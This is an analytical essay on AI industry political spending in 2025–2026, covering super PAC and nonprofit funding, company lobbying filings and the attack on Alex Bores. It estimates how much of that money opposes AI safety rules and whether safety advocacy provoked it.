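Leading the Future's super PACs name their donors, but its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, reports neither its donors nor most of its spending to the FEC. It can mention candidates in its advertisements with little disclosure as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat". According to NOTUS, such a group only has to file an annual tax return showing its total fundraising.

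Public records do little to narrow down how much Build American AI might have spent. NOTUS appears to report that Leading the Future gave it $5 million in 2025, but the main committee's accounts show that the committee could have given it at most about $1 million. The committee received $50.3 million and ended the year with $39.3 million, so it paid out $11 million, of which $10 million went to the two super PACs.

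Other donors may have given Build American AI far more. The network claimed $140 million, about $64 million more than its super PACs had received at the time. If donors paid all of that $64 million and it went to Build American AI, the nonprofit received much more than the super PACs spent on independent expenditures. If most of it was pledges that donors never paid, Build American AI may be fairly small. The super PACs had reported no further large donations by October, so there is little sign that the money later reached them. Build American AI's tax returns could settle much of the question.

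A third nonprofit, Innovation Council Action, has the support of White House adviser David Sacks and plans to rate members of Congress on their support for President Trump's AI agenda. It said it would spend $100 million, according to Transformer. Estimates should exclude this planned amount until records show actual spending.

The money behind the super PACs on the Public First side is harder to trace. Public First Action, a nonprofit, had given them about $15 million by the end of June, equal to nearly three-quarters of the $20.8 million they had spent by July. If it kept to Anthropic's conditions, that money came from other donors, whose names are not public.

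Filings show that a few people have given directly to the super PACs. By April these donors included Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000. Cohen told Transformer that Leading the Future had "motivated me in particular". His gift is a small example of opposition to safety rules provoking spending in support of them.

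### The Delaware companies

Leading the Future's super PACs disclose their donors but not the businesses that ultimately receive most of their money. American Mission has paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big has paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of an analysis by The Intercept. The combined $38.7 million exceeds the two committees' $35 million of independent expenditures, probably because the companies were also paid for research, polling and consulting. The payments overlap heavily with the $37.6 million of independent expenditures, so adding the two figures would count much of the same money twice.

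Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC about this arrangement on 5 May 2026, arguing that the two companies are shells that pass the money on to the businesses that do the work. Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and use mail centres in Nevada as addresses. Neither has a website, and Campaign Legal Center found no clients outside the network. Yet the super PACs reported paying them for a wide range of work, including television advertising, text messages and, in Lantern's case, polling.

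Federal law requires a political committee to name anyone it pays more than $200 in a year. Under a 1983 FEC opinion, a committee that hires a media firm need not list the firm's subcontractors. The FEC allowed this because the firm was separate from the committee, negotiated with it as an independent business and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center says Summit Ridge and Lantern fail these tests and that the super PACs should therefore have named the final recipients.

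The outcome is uncertain. The FEC has acted against committees that hid payments in this way, including Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign, which paid an Iowa state senator through a consulting firm. But in a 2022 case, three commissioners took the narrower view that a committee must report whom a vendor pays only if the vendor merely passes money to its intended recipient. Leading the Future says its methods are legal.

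The arrangement makes it harder to estimate *h*, the harm that each opposing dollar does, because outsiders cannot see how much of the money bought airtime and how much went to fees. It does not hide the super PACs' donors or change their reported spending totals. The FEC could order the committees to name the final recipients, but as of late October it had too few commissioners to act on the complaint.

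## Which spending opposes safety rules and which serves other business aims

Only a small part of what AI companies spend on federal lobbying seems to oppose safety rules, but their lobbying reports are too vague to estimate the share precisely. To estimate it, an analyst has to work out what the companies lobbied about and which side they took. Their motives don't matter at this stage, because a company that fights an audit requirement purely to save money is still opposing a safety rule.

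### Which side Anthropic is on

Some of the AI industry's political spending supports safety rules. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, and it gave $40 million to a group that promotes AI safeguards. It also accounted for 45 per cent of the federal lobbying spending that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia reported for the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's record contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action and told POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO also noted that some of the companies favour more oversight.

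But not all of Anthropic's lobbying should be counted as support for safety rules. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and model evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

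Lobbying for this draft opposes safety rules if Congress would otherwise pass the stronger bill, because the draft would then weaken the law. If Congress would otherwise pass nothing, the draft would add a federal power to block dangerous models but eliminate some state rules. Anthropic's filings cannot show how much it spent promoting the draft.

OpenAI is also hard to place. It opposed SB 1047 and later supported SB 315. According to Revolving Door Project's *Sam Altman* (2026), it worked with the White House on an executive order of 2 June 2026 that lets companies give the government their models for up to 30 days of cybersecurity evaluation before release. This voluntary scheme could lead to compulsory testing or give Congress a reason not to require any.

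### What four companies lobby on

The table shows which subjects four companies named in their federal lobbying reports for the first half of 2026. It draws on the first-quarter reports of Anthropic (2026) and Nvidia (2026), Anthropic's second-quarter *Lobbying Report*, and Meta's first-quarter report as reproduced by the data site Quiver Quantitative (2026). The OpenAI column relies on summaries by Axios and the Revolving Door Project. A dash means that these sources do not mention the subject, though the company may still have lobbied on it.

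| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Nvidia | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls and chips | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Defence and government procurement | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Energy and data centres | "Infrastructure" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Competition and antitrust | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Children's safety | – | Yes | – | Yes |
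| Preemption | – | – | – | Through an outside firm |
| Safety standards | – | Yes | – | Possibly |

OpenAI's descriptions of its lobbying are the least informative. In the first half of 2026 it listed nearly the same few subjects as in its *Lobbying Report* for the last quarter of 2025, although its quarterly spending rose by about a third. Some of its work evidently goes beyond those subjects. According to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026), OpenAI hired lobbyists and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google as fights over data centres and energy use required a larger presence in Washington. Gold reported that by the third quarter AI labs were also lobbying on antitrust.

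Nvidia lobbies mainly to protect its sales. In its first-quarter lobbying report, it listed five issue codes but named bills only under trade, including the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, which both concern export controls. Under the other four codes (energy, labour and competition, computers, and defence), it wrote that no specific legislation was pending. The report does not mention safety plans, audits or incident reports.

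The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting to countries under arms embargoes, including China. Nvidia and the White House opposed it, and lawmakers left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Whether Nvidia was opposing a safety rule depends on how the term is defined. Some safety advocates support chip controls because the controls slow the development of powerful models in China, and Anthropic lists them among the policies it wants. But the Act would also have helped American companies that buy scarce chips, so its supporters had commercial motives too.

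Meta's lobbying covers far more subjects. Its first-quarter report names about 40 bills, roughly half of them about children or teenagers online. Others deal with scams, undersea cables, electricity lines and building permits, and Meta also lobbied on digital services taxes and visas for skilled workers. At most three of the bills bear on the rules that safety advocates want: one to protect AI whistleblowers, one on the legal liability of AI developers, and the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. Axios reported that Meta also lobbied on "AI transparency" in the second quarter, a term that might mean safety disclosures or just labels on AI-generated images.

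Other large technology companies lobby on a similar mix of issues. Axios reported that in the first quarter Microsoft concentrated on AI in education, tax, digital trade, children's online safety, patents, cloud computing and copyright, while Google lobbied on children's safety, copyright, chips and training workers to use AI. Counting these companies' full lobbying budgets as opposition to safety rules would therefore greatly overstate that opposition.

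### One filing, line by line

Anthropic's report for the second quarter of 2026 is a good one to classify because it is unusually detailed, with 25 distinct lines describing what the company lobbied on.

| Subject | Lines in the report | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls, chips and copying of models | Export controls and distillation; distillation; AI diffusion rule; MATCH Act; AI OVERWATCH Act; Chip Security Act | 6 |
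| Defence, procurement and intelligence | Procurement, supply-chain risk and acceptable use; annual defence bill; Responsible AI Defense Act; Secure and Accountable Military AI Act; annual intelligence bill | 5 |
| Jobs and the economy | Workforce and economy; Workforce Transparency Act; Economy of the Future Commission Act; AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | 4 |
| Possible safety rules | Legislation, regulations and standards; oversight; AI National Security Safeguards Act | 3 |
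| Cybersecurity and infrastructure | Reliability, cybersecurity, infrastructure and national security; Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act | 2 |
| Children's safety | GUARD Act; KIDS Act | 2 |
| Energy | Energy infrastructure | 1 |
| Health | AI in health care | 1 |
| Federal budget | Budget, including the Energy Department's Genesis programme | 1 |

Distillation means training one model on another's output, which can let a competitor copy some of the original model's abilities cheaply. Anthropic lobbied on its acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models, in connection with the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department).

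On a narrow reading, 3 of the 25 lines, or 12 per cent, concern safety rules. Adding the two bills on military AI and the six lines on export controls would raise the share to 44 per cent. Neither figure estimates *o*, because Anthropic may well have lobbied for stronger rules on many of these lines.

A single line in a lobbying disclosure can cover lobbying in opposite directions. Anthropic wants export controls on chips. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic itself, which took its models offline and led to hurried negotiations, according to Axios. The company's lobbying on "export controls" that quarter could therefore have included asking for tighter limits on chips and looser limits on its own models.

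### Why counting lines is not counting dollars

A line might represent one phone call or three months of work, and each company decides how finely to divide its descriptions. Anthropic listed 16 lines in the first quarter of 2026 and 25 in the second, an increase of 56 per cent, while its spending rose by 26 per cent.

In the first quarter, only one of Anthropic's 16 lobbying lines, "Legislation, Regulations and Standards", clearly fitted the narrow category of possible safety rules. If every line cost the same, Anthropic spent about $98,000 on possible safety rules in the first quarter and $236,000 in the second. Most of the increase comes from two lines it added, on oversight and the AI National Security Safeguards Act. Its lobbyists may have discussed both subjects earlier under the more general heading, so the increase may partly reflect more detailed reporting.

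Anthropic's report also repeats lines under different issue codes, which brings the total to 76. The repetition barely affects the shares, because every line appears three times except the one on energy, which appears four times. It could badly distort the shares in a report that repeated some lines much more often than others.

Counting lobbyists does not show which spending opposes safety rules and which serves other business aims. In the second quarter, Anthropic listed the same seven people under computers, science and defence, and did not disclose how they divided their time.

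An outside lobbying firm's report sometimes lists a subject that the client's own report omits. McGinley LLC (2026), whose only lobbyist on the Meta account is a former White House cabinet secretary, earned $90,000 from Meta in the first quarter. The firm reported discussing "state AI law preemption issues", which do not appear in the text of Meta's own report as reproduced by Quiver Quantitative. The firm also worked on trade, the Kids Online Safety Act and energy for data centres, so $90,000 is the most Meta could have paid it to lobby on preemption that quarter, and the actual amount could be far lower.

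### Preemption serves several aims

Companies have an ordinary commercial reason to want one national rule. A developer that sells the same model in every state would rather write one safety plan and report incidents under one deadline than track each state's requirements. It could prefer uniform rules even if they were as strict as the strictest state's.

But preemption can also remove safety rules, as the 2025 moratorium would have done, so companies that lobbied for it were opposing safety regulation, whatever their reasons. A federal law that applied Illinois's audit requirement nationwide would instead strengthen safety rules in most states, even though it would override Illinois's own law.

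Some companies may want preemption mainly because of state laws unrelated to catastrophic risk. Meta complains of a "patchwork" of laws on young people's use of the internet, and wants app stores to check ages and ask parents for approval. McGinley LLC listed preemption alongside the Kids Online Safety Act. Meta might lobby for a federal law because it would override state rules on chatbots for children, even if the law would also override state safety rules for frontier models. That lobbying would still count toward *o*, but probably not toward *r*, the share of opposing money that safety advocacy induced.

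If a lobbying report names a specific bill, an analyst can compare the safety rules the bill would add with those it would remove. If the report mentions only "uniform federal policy", a range is more honest than a single estimate. The same caution applies to the annual defence bill, which appears in the Anthropic and Nvidia reports. Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the previous year's version, so an entry that appears to be about defence could also cover preemption.

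### A range for the opposing share

The filings don't establish an exact value for *o*, but they make some values much more plausible than others. The table gives a low and a high guess of *o*, informed by the filings, for each company in the first quarter of 2026.

| Company | Reported spending | Low guess | High guess | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.08 million | 1% | 20% | Few relevant bills, but some work on preemption |
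| Anthropic | $1.56 million | 0% | 10% | Supports several safety laws, but drafted a bill that advocates call weak |
| Nvidia | $1.29 million | 0% | 5% | Names chip controls but no rules for model developers |
| OpenAI | $1.02 million | 5% | 50% | Too little detail to narrow the range |
| Total | $10.95 million | 1% | 20% | |

By these guesses, the four companies spent between $0.1 million and $2.1 million opposing safety rules that quarter. If chip export controls count as safety rules, the high guess for Nvidia might rise to 50 per cent, which would raise the high total to $2.7 million, or 25 per cent. Meta accounts for two-thirds of the $2.1 million, so the reports of its other outside firms would be the best source of evidence for narrowing the range.

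The opposing share of election spending, *o*, is probably much higher. Leading the Future's super PACs had made $37.6 million in independent expenditures by late October 2026, including about $8 million against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. If only the attacks on Bores count as opposition to safety rules, the share is a little over 20 per cent. Counting everything except the $2.5 million that Building the Future spent on candidates who favour data centres raises it to 93 per cent. Most of the uncertainty comes from about $27 million spent for and against other candidates. The network wants a national framework in place of state rules, so this money is hard to classify for the same reason as lobbying on preemption.

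Lobbying and election spending therefore need separate values of *o*. The lobbying range would understate super PACs' opposition to safety rules, while applying the super PAC range to lobbying would count Meta's lobbying on undersea cables and children's safety as opposition to those rules.

### Lobbying compared with revenue

A company's lobbying can grow because the company itself is growing. A larger company has more customers, contracts and legal disputes, and so more reasons to talk to the government. Comparing lobbying spending with revenue gives a rough check on whether company growth alone could explain the increase.

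OpenAI spent $920,000 on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, according to the website Ithildin, or about $270 for every $1 million of revenue. Its revenue that quarter was about $3.4 billion, based on The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), which reported revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier.

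*Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë, reports that the three companies together spent nearly $6 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 and that each set a record. To beat their earlier records, OpenAI must have spent more than $1.20 million, Anthropic more than $1.97 million and Nvidia more than $1.29 million, which leaves at most about $2.7 million for OpenAI. The combined total is well below POGO's $7.5 million, as expected if POGO counted outside firms' fees twice.

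| Company | Quarter | Lobbying | Revenue | Lobbying per $1 million of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Third, 2025 | $0.92 million | about $3.4 billion | about $270 |
| OpenAI | Third, 2026 | $1.2 million to $2.7 million | about $10 billion | $120 to $270 |
| Meta | Second, 2025 | $5.96 million | $47.5 billion | $125 |
| Meta | Second, 2026 | $5.99 million | $60.8 billion | $99 |

OpenAI's ratio therefore fell or stayed about the same. It could have stayed the same only if Anthropic and Nvidia narrowly beat their old records. OpenAI's lobbying spending in the second quarter was 1.9 times what it had been a year earlier. If it grew at the same rate in the third quarter, it would have reached about $1.8 million, and the ratio would have fallen by a third.

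Meta's ratio of lobbying spending to revenue fell by about a fifth because its revenue grew by 28 per cent (Meta, 2026) while its lobbying spending hardly changed from $5.96 million a year earlier (Quiver Quantitative, 2025).

If the ratio is flat or falling, the company's growth is enough to explain the rise in its total lobbying, so the rise is not by itself evidence of backlash. There could still have been a backlash, though. Suppose, with invented shares, that OpenAI spent 5 per cent of its $920,000 against safety rules in 2025 and 25 per cent of $1.8 million a year later. Its spending against safety rules would have risen nearly tenfold, from $46,000 to $450,000, while the ratio fell by a third.

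Comparing lobbying spending with revenue is also an imperfect measure of effort, because a company that triples its sales doesn't need three times as many lobbyists to follow the same bills. A falling ratio is therefore normal for a fast-growing company and could hide an unusual increase in lobbying. The ratio also leaves out other political spending, such as the Brockmans' personal $25 million gift to Leading the Future in September 2025, which was about 27 times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying that quarter.

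### How companies explain their lobbying

The companies describe their lobbying as a normal part of doing business. Meta writes that its political activity aims to ensure that it "maintains a voice in public policy discussions that affect our business". Its listed priorities include privacy, young users, competition, economic growth and "pro-innovation" regulation of AI. Nvidia's policy is to support political causes that its managers consider in the company's best interests.

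According to a Financial Times report summarised by Digi.no, lobbyists and political experts attribute the recent increase to a growing number of policy fights and the industry's wish for a more permanent presence in Washington. The report also describes the companies as trying to limit regulation and influence the rules on data centres and advanced models. Michael Beckel of the campaign group Issue One similarly told Fortune (2026) that companies in every sector "want to have friends in Washington".

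These explanations fit the filings, which cover chips, copyright, energy and children's safety far more than rules on catastrophic risk. Beckel's agreement makes them somewhat more credible, since he has no reason to make the companies look better. But a company fighting safety rules could give the same explanations, because rules that raise its costs or delay its products also affect its business.

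## Whether safety advocacy causes the spending

The last factor in the formula for induced opposition is *r*, the share of opposing money that companies would not have spent without safety advocacy. No filing can show it, because it depends on what companies would have spent if safety groups had never campaigned. Indirect evidence suggests that *r* is fairly low for lobbying and higher, but very uncertain, for election money.

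### What draws lobbyists to an issue

Lobbyists concentrate on issues where the government is active. In *Drawing Lobbyists to Washington* (2005), Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues grouped more than 45,000 federal lobbying reports from 1996 to 2000 by the 74 issue codes that filers choose from. They matched 56 of those codes to counts of congressional hearings and tested whether issues with more hearings also had more lobbying.

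Each extra hearing on an issue in a year went with about 1.7 more lobbying reports from organisations with their own lobbyists and 2.9 more from outside firms. The average issue had 12 hearings a year and the busiest had 119, so the difference between them could amount to hundreds of reports. The link weakened after an adjustment for lobbying's tendency to continue from one period to the next. In that test, which covered only 21 issues, an extra hearing went with about two more reports from outside firms but only 0.25 more from organisations, a result on the edge of statistical significance.

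The number of businesses in the related industries had no significant effect in the final test. AI companies could still be lobbying more because they have grown. The researchers had only two years of data on businesses, and AI companies have grown more in revenue than in number.

A follow-up study, *Congressional and Presidential Effects on the Demand for Lobbying* (Baumgartner, Larsen-Price and colleagues, 2009), also found that hearings mattered more than government budgets and that much lobbying responds to regulation.

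If AI follows the same pattern, safety groups provoke spending mainly by getting the government to act. A bill with a serious chance of passing should provoke far more spending than a report that no legislator acts on. But companies would also lobby on a bill that a legislator wrote without help from any safety group. Estimating *r* therefore requires judging how much of the government's activity on AI safety would have happened without these groups. Leech and colleagues also note that hearings attract supporters as well as opponents.

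Climate policy offers a longer record. Brulle (2018), in *The climate lobby*, searched federal lobbying reports for terms such as "global warming" and "cap and trade". He calculated the share of each sector's reports that used these terms and applied that share to the sector's spending. The table shows his figures for six Congresses, in 2016 dollars.

| Congress | Hearings on climate change | Climate bills introduced | Climate lobbying |
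|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2006 | 20 | 100 | $92.5 million |
| 2007–2008 | 157 | 124 | $442.8 million |
| 2009–2010 | 107 | 248 | $715.5 million |
| 2011–2012 | 41 | 114 | $315.3 million |
| 2013–2014 | 53 | 234 | $228.9 million |
| 2015–2016 | 51 | 92 | $153.8 million |

Spending on climate lobbying peaked when a climate law had its best chance of passing. In 2009 Democrats controlled the White House and both houses of Congress, and in June the House passed the Waxman-Markey climate bill by 219 votes to 212, according to Drexel University's *Fossil Fuel Industries*. The number of hearings or bills tracked spending less closely. Hearings fell by a third between 2007–2008 and 2009–2010, while spending rose by 62 per cent. In 2013–2014 members introduced nearly as many bills as at the peak, but companies and groups spent only a third as much. Brulle explains that divided government had made those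 bills mostly symbolic. He calls this part of his analysis "primarily anecdotal" because it covers only eight Congresses.

By 2015–2016 climate lobbying had fallen 79 per cent from its peak, so most of the peak spending seems to have depended on a law having a realistic chance of passing. Environmental groups were only one reason it had that chance. Brulle also mentions Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* and the elections that gave Democrats control.

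Environmental groups and renewable energy companies together spent about a tenth as much as business associations and the industries that produce or use fossil fuels. After 2005 that ratio stayed roughly constant while both sides' spending rose and fell. The simplest explanation is that both were responding to the same bills. If AI safety groups and AI companies also increased their spending at the same time, that would be weak evidence that one had provoked the other.

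### Spending before the first safety laws

Much of the growth in AI lobbying came before safety advocates had won any frontier safety law. The table lists the yearly increases in Tanglis and O'Grady's count of AI lobbyists alongside the main events in safety legislation.

| Year | Increase in AI lobbyists | Safety legislation that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 878 | Senators outline a federal licensing law |
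| 2024 | 891 | California passes SB 1047 and Newsom vetoes it |
| 2025 | 469 | California and New York enact safety laws |

About 79 per cent of the three-year increase came before 2025, the year advocates finally won, so their victories cannot explain most of it. The increase was also smallest that year. Many of these lobbyists also worked for organisations that a frontier safety law would barely affect.

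But a bill can provoke spending long before it becomes law. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose by $1.5 million in 2024, more than half of its total increase between 2023 and 2025. The company was fighting SB 1047 that year, though in California, not Congress. The 2023 figures are better evidence of baseline spending because Wiener had not yet introduced the bill. Safety advocates may have influenced the congressional hearings in 2023, but ChatGPT's success would probably have brought AI companies to Washington anyway.

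Election money arrived later and much more suddenly, roughly as it would in a backlash. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Leading the Future's super PACs, which did not exist before August, raised about $51 million by the end of that year. The network planned to start work in 2025 in New York and California, the two states where safety bills were furthest advanced, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* (2025).

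Two other explanations fit the timing just as well. On 1 July the Senate had rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, mostly for reasons other than catastrophic risk, so companies that wanted preemption had a new reason to help elect a friendlier Congress. Anyone who wanted to influence the 2026 primaries also had to start raising money in 2025. Transformer cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, joined early conversations that year about promoting industry-friendly policies. If those conversations were in the spring, the idea came before both votes.

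### What the spenders say

At its launch, Leading the Future promised to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose the others. Accompanying statements attacked policies that would "make it impossible to build" or help China overtake the United States. Those descriptions could refer to a safety law, but also to rules on copyright, data centres or hiring software.

By 2026 the network was naming Anthropic as an opponent. Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders, said it had predicted "from day one" that Anthropic, its investors and the "dark-money groups it funds" would spend millions to elect Bores (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, Associated Press). This claim makes the network's spending look defensive, which gives Vlasto a good reason to make it. Anthropic announced its first gift to Public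 First Action in February 2026, nearly six months after Leading the Future launched, so that gift can't have prompted the launch, though Anthropic's earlier support for state safety bills could have.

Adam Kovacevich, who founded the trade group Chamber of Progress, said in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that investors created Leading the Future in response to Anthropic's growing involvement in AI legislation. Without Anthropic's efforts to advance those laws, he said, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily."

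This is the clearest statement from anyone in the industry that *r* is high, but Kovacevich doesn't work for Leading the Future, and his own group asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. He also exaggerates Anthropic's role in the laws. Wiener wrote SB 1047 with nonprofit sponsors, and Anthropic gave it only tentative support after he amended it. This matters to a donor to those nonprofits because, if the industry was reacting to Anthropic, the nonprofits caused the reaction only to the extent that they created the bills Anthropic backed or influenced its decision to back them.

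The best evidence of a deliberate response to safety advocates comes from before the super PACs existed. In 2024 Politico described a loosely coordinated lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta and joined by Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI companies and the billionaire Charles Koch. They told lawmakers that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict safety rules would give America's lead to China. Representative Jay Obernolte, who had talked with IBM and its allies for months, told Politico that licensing frontier models was "the wrong path". Representative Ted Lieu, who had once described himself as "freaked out" by such models, by then wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent.

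At least some of that work was a response to safety advocacy, since nobody would pay lobbyists to rebut an argument that nobody was making. Politico's account gives no dollar figure for that part. The campaign also opposed proposals from outside the safety groups, since OpenAI had asked for licensing too. Meta gave its models away for anyone to download and had a commercial reason to fight a licensing system, whoever proposed it.

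### The attack on Alex Bores

A super PAC's choice of targets can reveal more than its statements, because attacking a candidate costs money. Leading the Future chose Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, as its first major target. He was running for the retiring Jerry Nadler's seat in New York's 12th congressional district, a wealthy and heavily Democratic part of Manhattan.

The total in headlines about a "$27 million proxy war" includes money both for and against Bores. The table lists the two amounts separately, using NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* and Rogelberg.

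| Spender | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | Against Bores | about $8 million |
| Public First network | For Bores | about $13 million |
| Other groups that favour AI safety rules | For Bores | about $6 million |
| Super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg | For Micah Lasher | $10 million |

Only the first row of the table is spending against safety rules. It makes up about 38 per cent of the roughly $21 million that the two AI networks spent and about 22 per cent of the $37 million in the table. Counting the whole "proxy war" as backlash would overstate spending against safety rules more than threefold.

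Leading the Future spent millions to keep out one supporter of the RAISE Act, but the attack probably had little to do with how the district's next representative would vote. Lasher, the favourite, had co-sponsored the act and also supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Brad Carson, who helps lead the Public First network, told Brown and colleagues that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that his side would win either way.

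Deterrence explains this better. Kovacevich thinks the network wanted other politicians to see what happens to someone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input. Bores also said the donors were trying to make an example of him. Leading the Future opposed his original bill and accepted the amended one, but kept calling his views extreme. Without the bill, the network would have had little reason to single out a state legislator in a safe Democratic seat.

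That is good evidence that the RAISE Act determined where about $8 million went, but weaker evidence that it caused donors to give the money. Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans had given Leading the Future about $50 million by the end of September 2025, before Bores began his campaign. If he had not run, the network might have spent the $8 million on other candidates or kept it for a later election.

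Almost all of the network's other federal spending supported candidates. Kovacevich says AI super PACs usually back incumbents, which is a common way for any industry to win allies. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans the super PACs backed in November lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but an industry seeking help with chips, energy or taxes might have backed many of the same candidates.

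#### Who was reacting to whom

In the Bores race, much of the spending by groups that favour safety rules was a reaction to the industry's spending. Moore (2026), in *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, reported for NPR that the spending against Bores came first and prompted groups linked to Anthropic to support him. Carson's committee formed explicitly to counter Leading the Future. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor who pledged about $3.5 million, said his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats" to make examples of candidates. OpenAI has not funded Leading the Future, though its president has. Groups that favour safety rules spent about $2.40 for Bores for every dollar that Leading the Future spent against him.

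The $19 million that outside groups spent supporting Bores does not seem to have provoked much more opposition. Bores said the industry's donors had pledged at the start of the race to spend $10 million to stop him, and they spent about $8 million. By contrast, Neyman's guess of 34 cents of new opposition per dollar would imply about $6.5 million on top of what the network already planned to spend.

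The comparison is rough because the $10 million pledge may have been partly bluster, and Neyman was estimating the response to early donations to the campaign itself. Leading the Future's spending against Bores also rose from about $2.5 million to $8 million in the last two months. Some of that increase may have been a response to his supporters, but campaigns usually spend most heavily just before a vote.

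Lasher won with 39 per cent of the vote. He told supporters that he would not take his cues from either AI company. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode AI, said the attacks had raised Bores from single digits in the polls to within a few thousand votes of winning. Moore thought it unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt Bores. Vlasto said only that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

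### The crypto precedent

The cryptocurrency industry, which had no comparable safety movement, built a network much like Leading the Future before the AI industry did. Fairshake and its affiliated super PACs spent about $135 million on the 2024 elections to win friendly treatment for the industry. A person familiar with Fairshake's approach told the *New Yorker* that it would help allies, but "if you are anti we will tear you apart". Many of its advertisements didn't mention cryptocurrency. Its preferred candidates won almost all their races, and the new Congress soon began passing bills that the industry wanted.

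The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Leading the Future copied Fairshake, and some of the same people worked on both. Vlasto had been Fairshake's spokesman and media strategist. Lehane had run much of the political work at Coinbase, one of Fairshake's main donors, before he joined OpenAI. He had used similar pressure earlier at Airbnb, and a former colleague there told the *New Yorker* that "the goal was intimidation". All of this comes from Transformer, which is strongly critical of the network, but the career histories are easy to check.

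Rick Claypool of Public Citizen studied Fairshake in 2024 and later predicted that "other sectors are going to try to duplicate this strategy". He was referring to industries in general, not just AI.

Fairshake therefore makes a low *r* more believable. A few rich investors who fear regulation can build such a network without any safety movement to oppose. Leading the Future had made $37.6 million in federal independent expenditures by late October 2026, 28 per cent of what Fairshake's network spent in 2024, so safety advocacy isn't needed to explain its size either.

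But cryptocurrency companies faced a serious threat from the government. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued Coinbase in 2023, and a loss could have ended much of the company's American business. In August 2025 AI companies faced no comparable federal action. The most immediate threats to developers of large models were the bills in California and New York, which safety groups had helped to write or promote. The cryptocurrency precedent shows that a regulatory threat is enough to produce a large super PAC, but not whether AI companies would have felt threatened enough if safety advocates had stayed out of politics.

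The AI industry took its method from Fairshake, but it attacked Bores because of the RAISE Act.

### Did advocates create their own enemies?

People who support AI safety work disagree about whether safety advocacy causes the spending. Donors from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, fund much of the work on AI safety. Some supporters argued about the question in the comments on *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, an EA forum post that expressed unease about the growing political spending on both sides. One commenter replied that the AI safety community had probably "created their own enemies" by focusing so much on gaining influence and power.

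The commenter said that opponents attack effective altruists much more than they attack people who work on AI ethics, which covers problems such as discrimination by algorithms and misinformation. The commenter also said that SB 1047 caused an uproar, while other AI bills received little attention even though they would have burdened small companies more. If companies simply disliked regulation, the commenter argued, they would have fought those bills at least as hard.

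Other participants had answers to both puzzles. They suggested that safety advocates may draw more attacks because they are better at ordinary politics or because policymakers like their ideas more, and that opponents have little reason to attack a movement that is unlikely to win. One participant distinguished the claim that advocates' pursuit of influence created the industry's hostility from the claim that it only gave an already hostile industry useful material for attack ads, and found the first claim implausible. The original commenter insisted on the first claim and said the others were assuming a conflict whose origin they were supposed to explain.

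Mike Levine disagreed with the commenter's premise, arguing that blaming safety advocates for the conflict means treating an unregulated industry as the natural state and any attempt at oversight as an attack. In his view, advocates "merely activated and organized opposition that was always latently there", because companies had a commercial interest from the start in avoiding rules.

Levine may be right about blame, but his argument does not imply that *r* is zero. Hostility appears in filings only when someone spends money on it. If safety advocacy prompted that spending, the spending is induced opposition, even if the hostility already existed. *r* is low only if something else, such as rules on children's chatbots, data centres or copyright, was about to prompt the same opposition.

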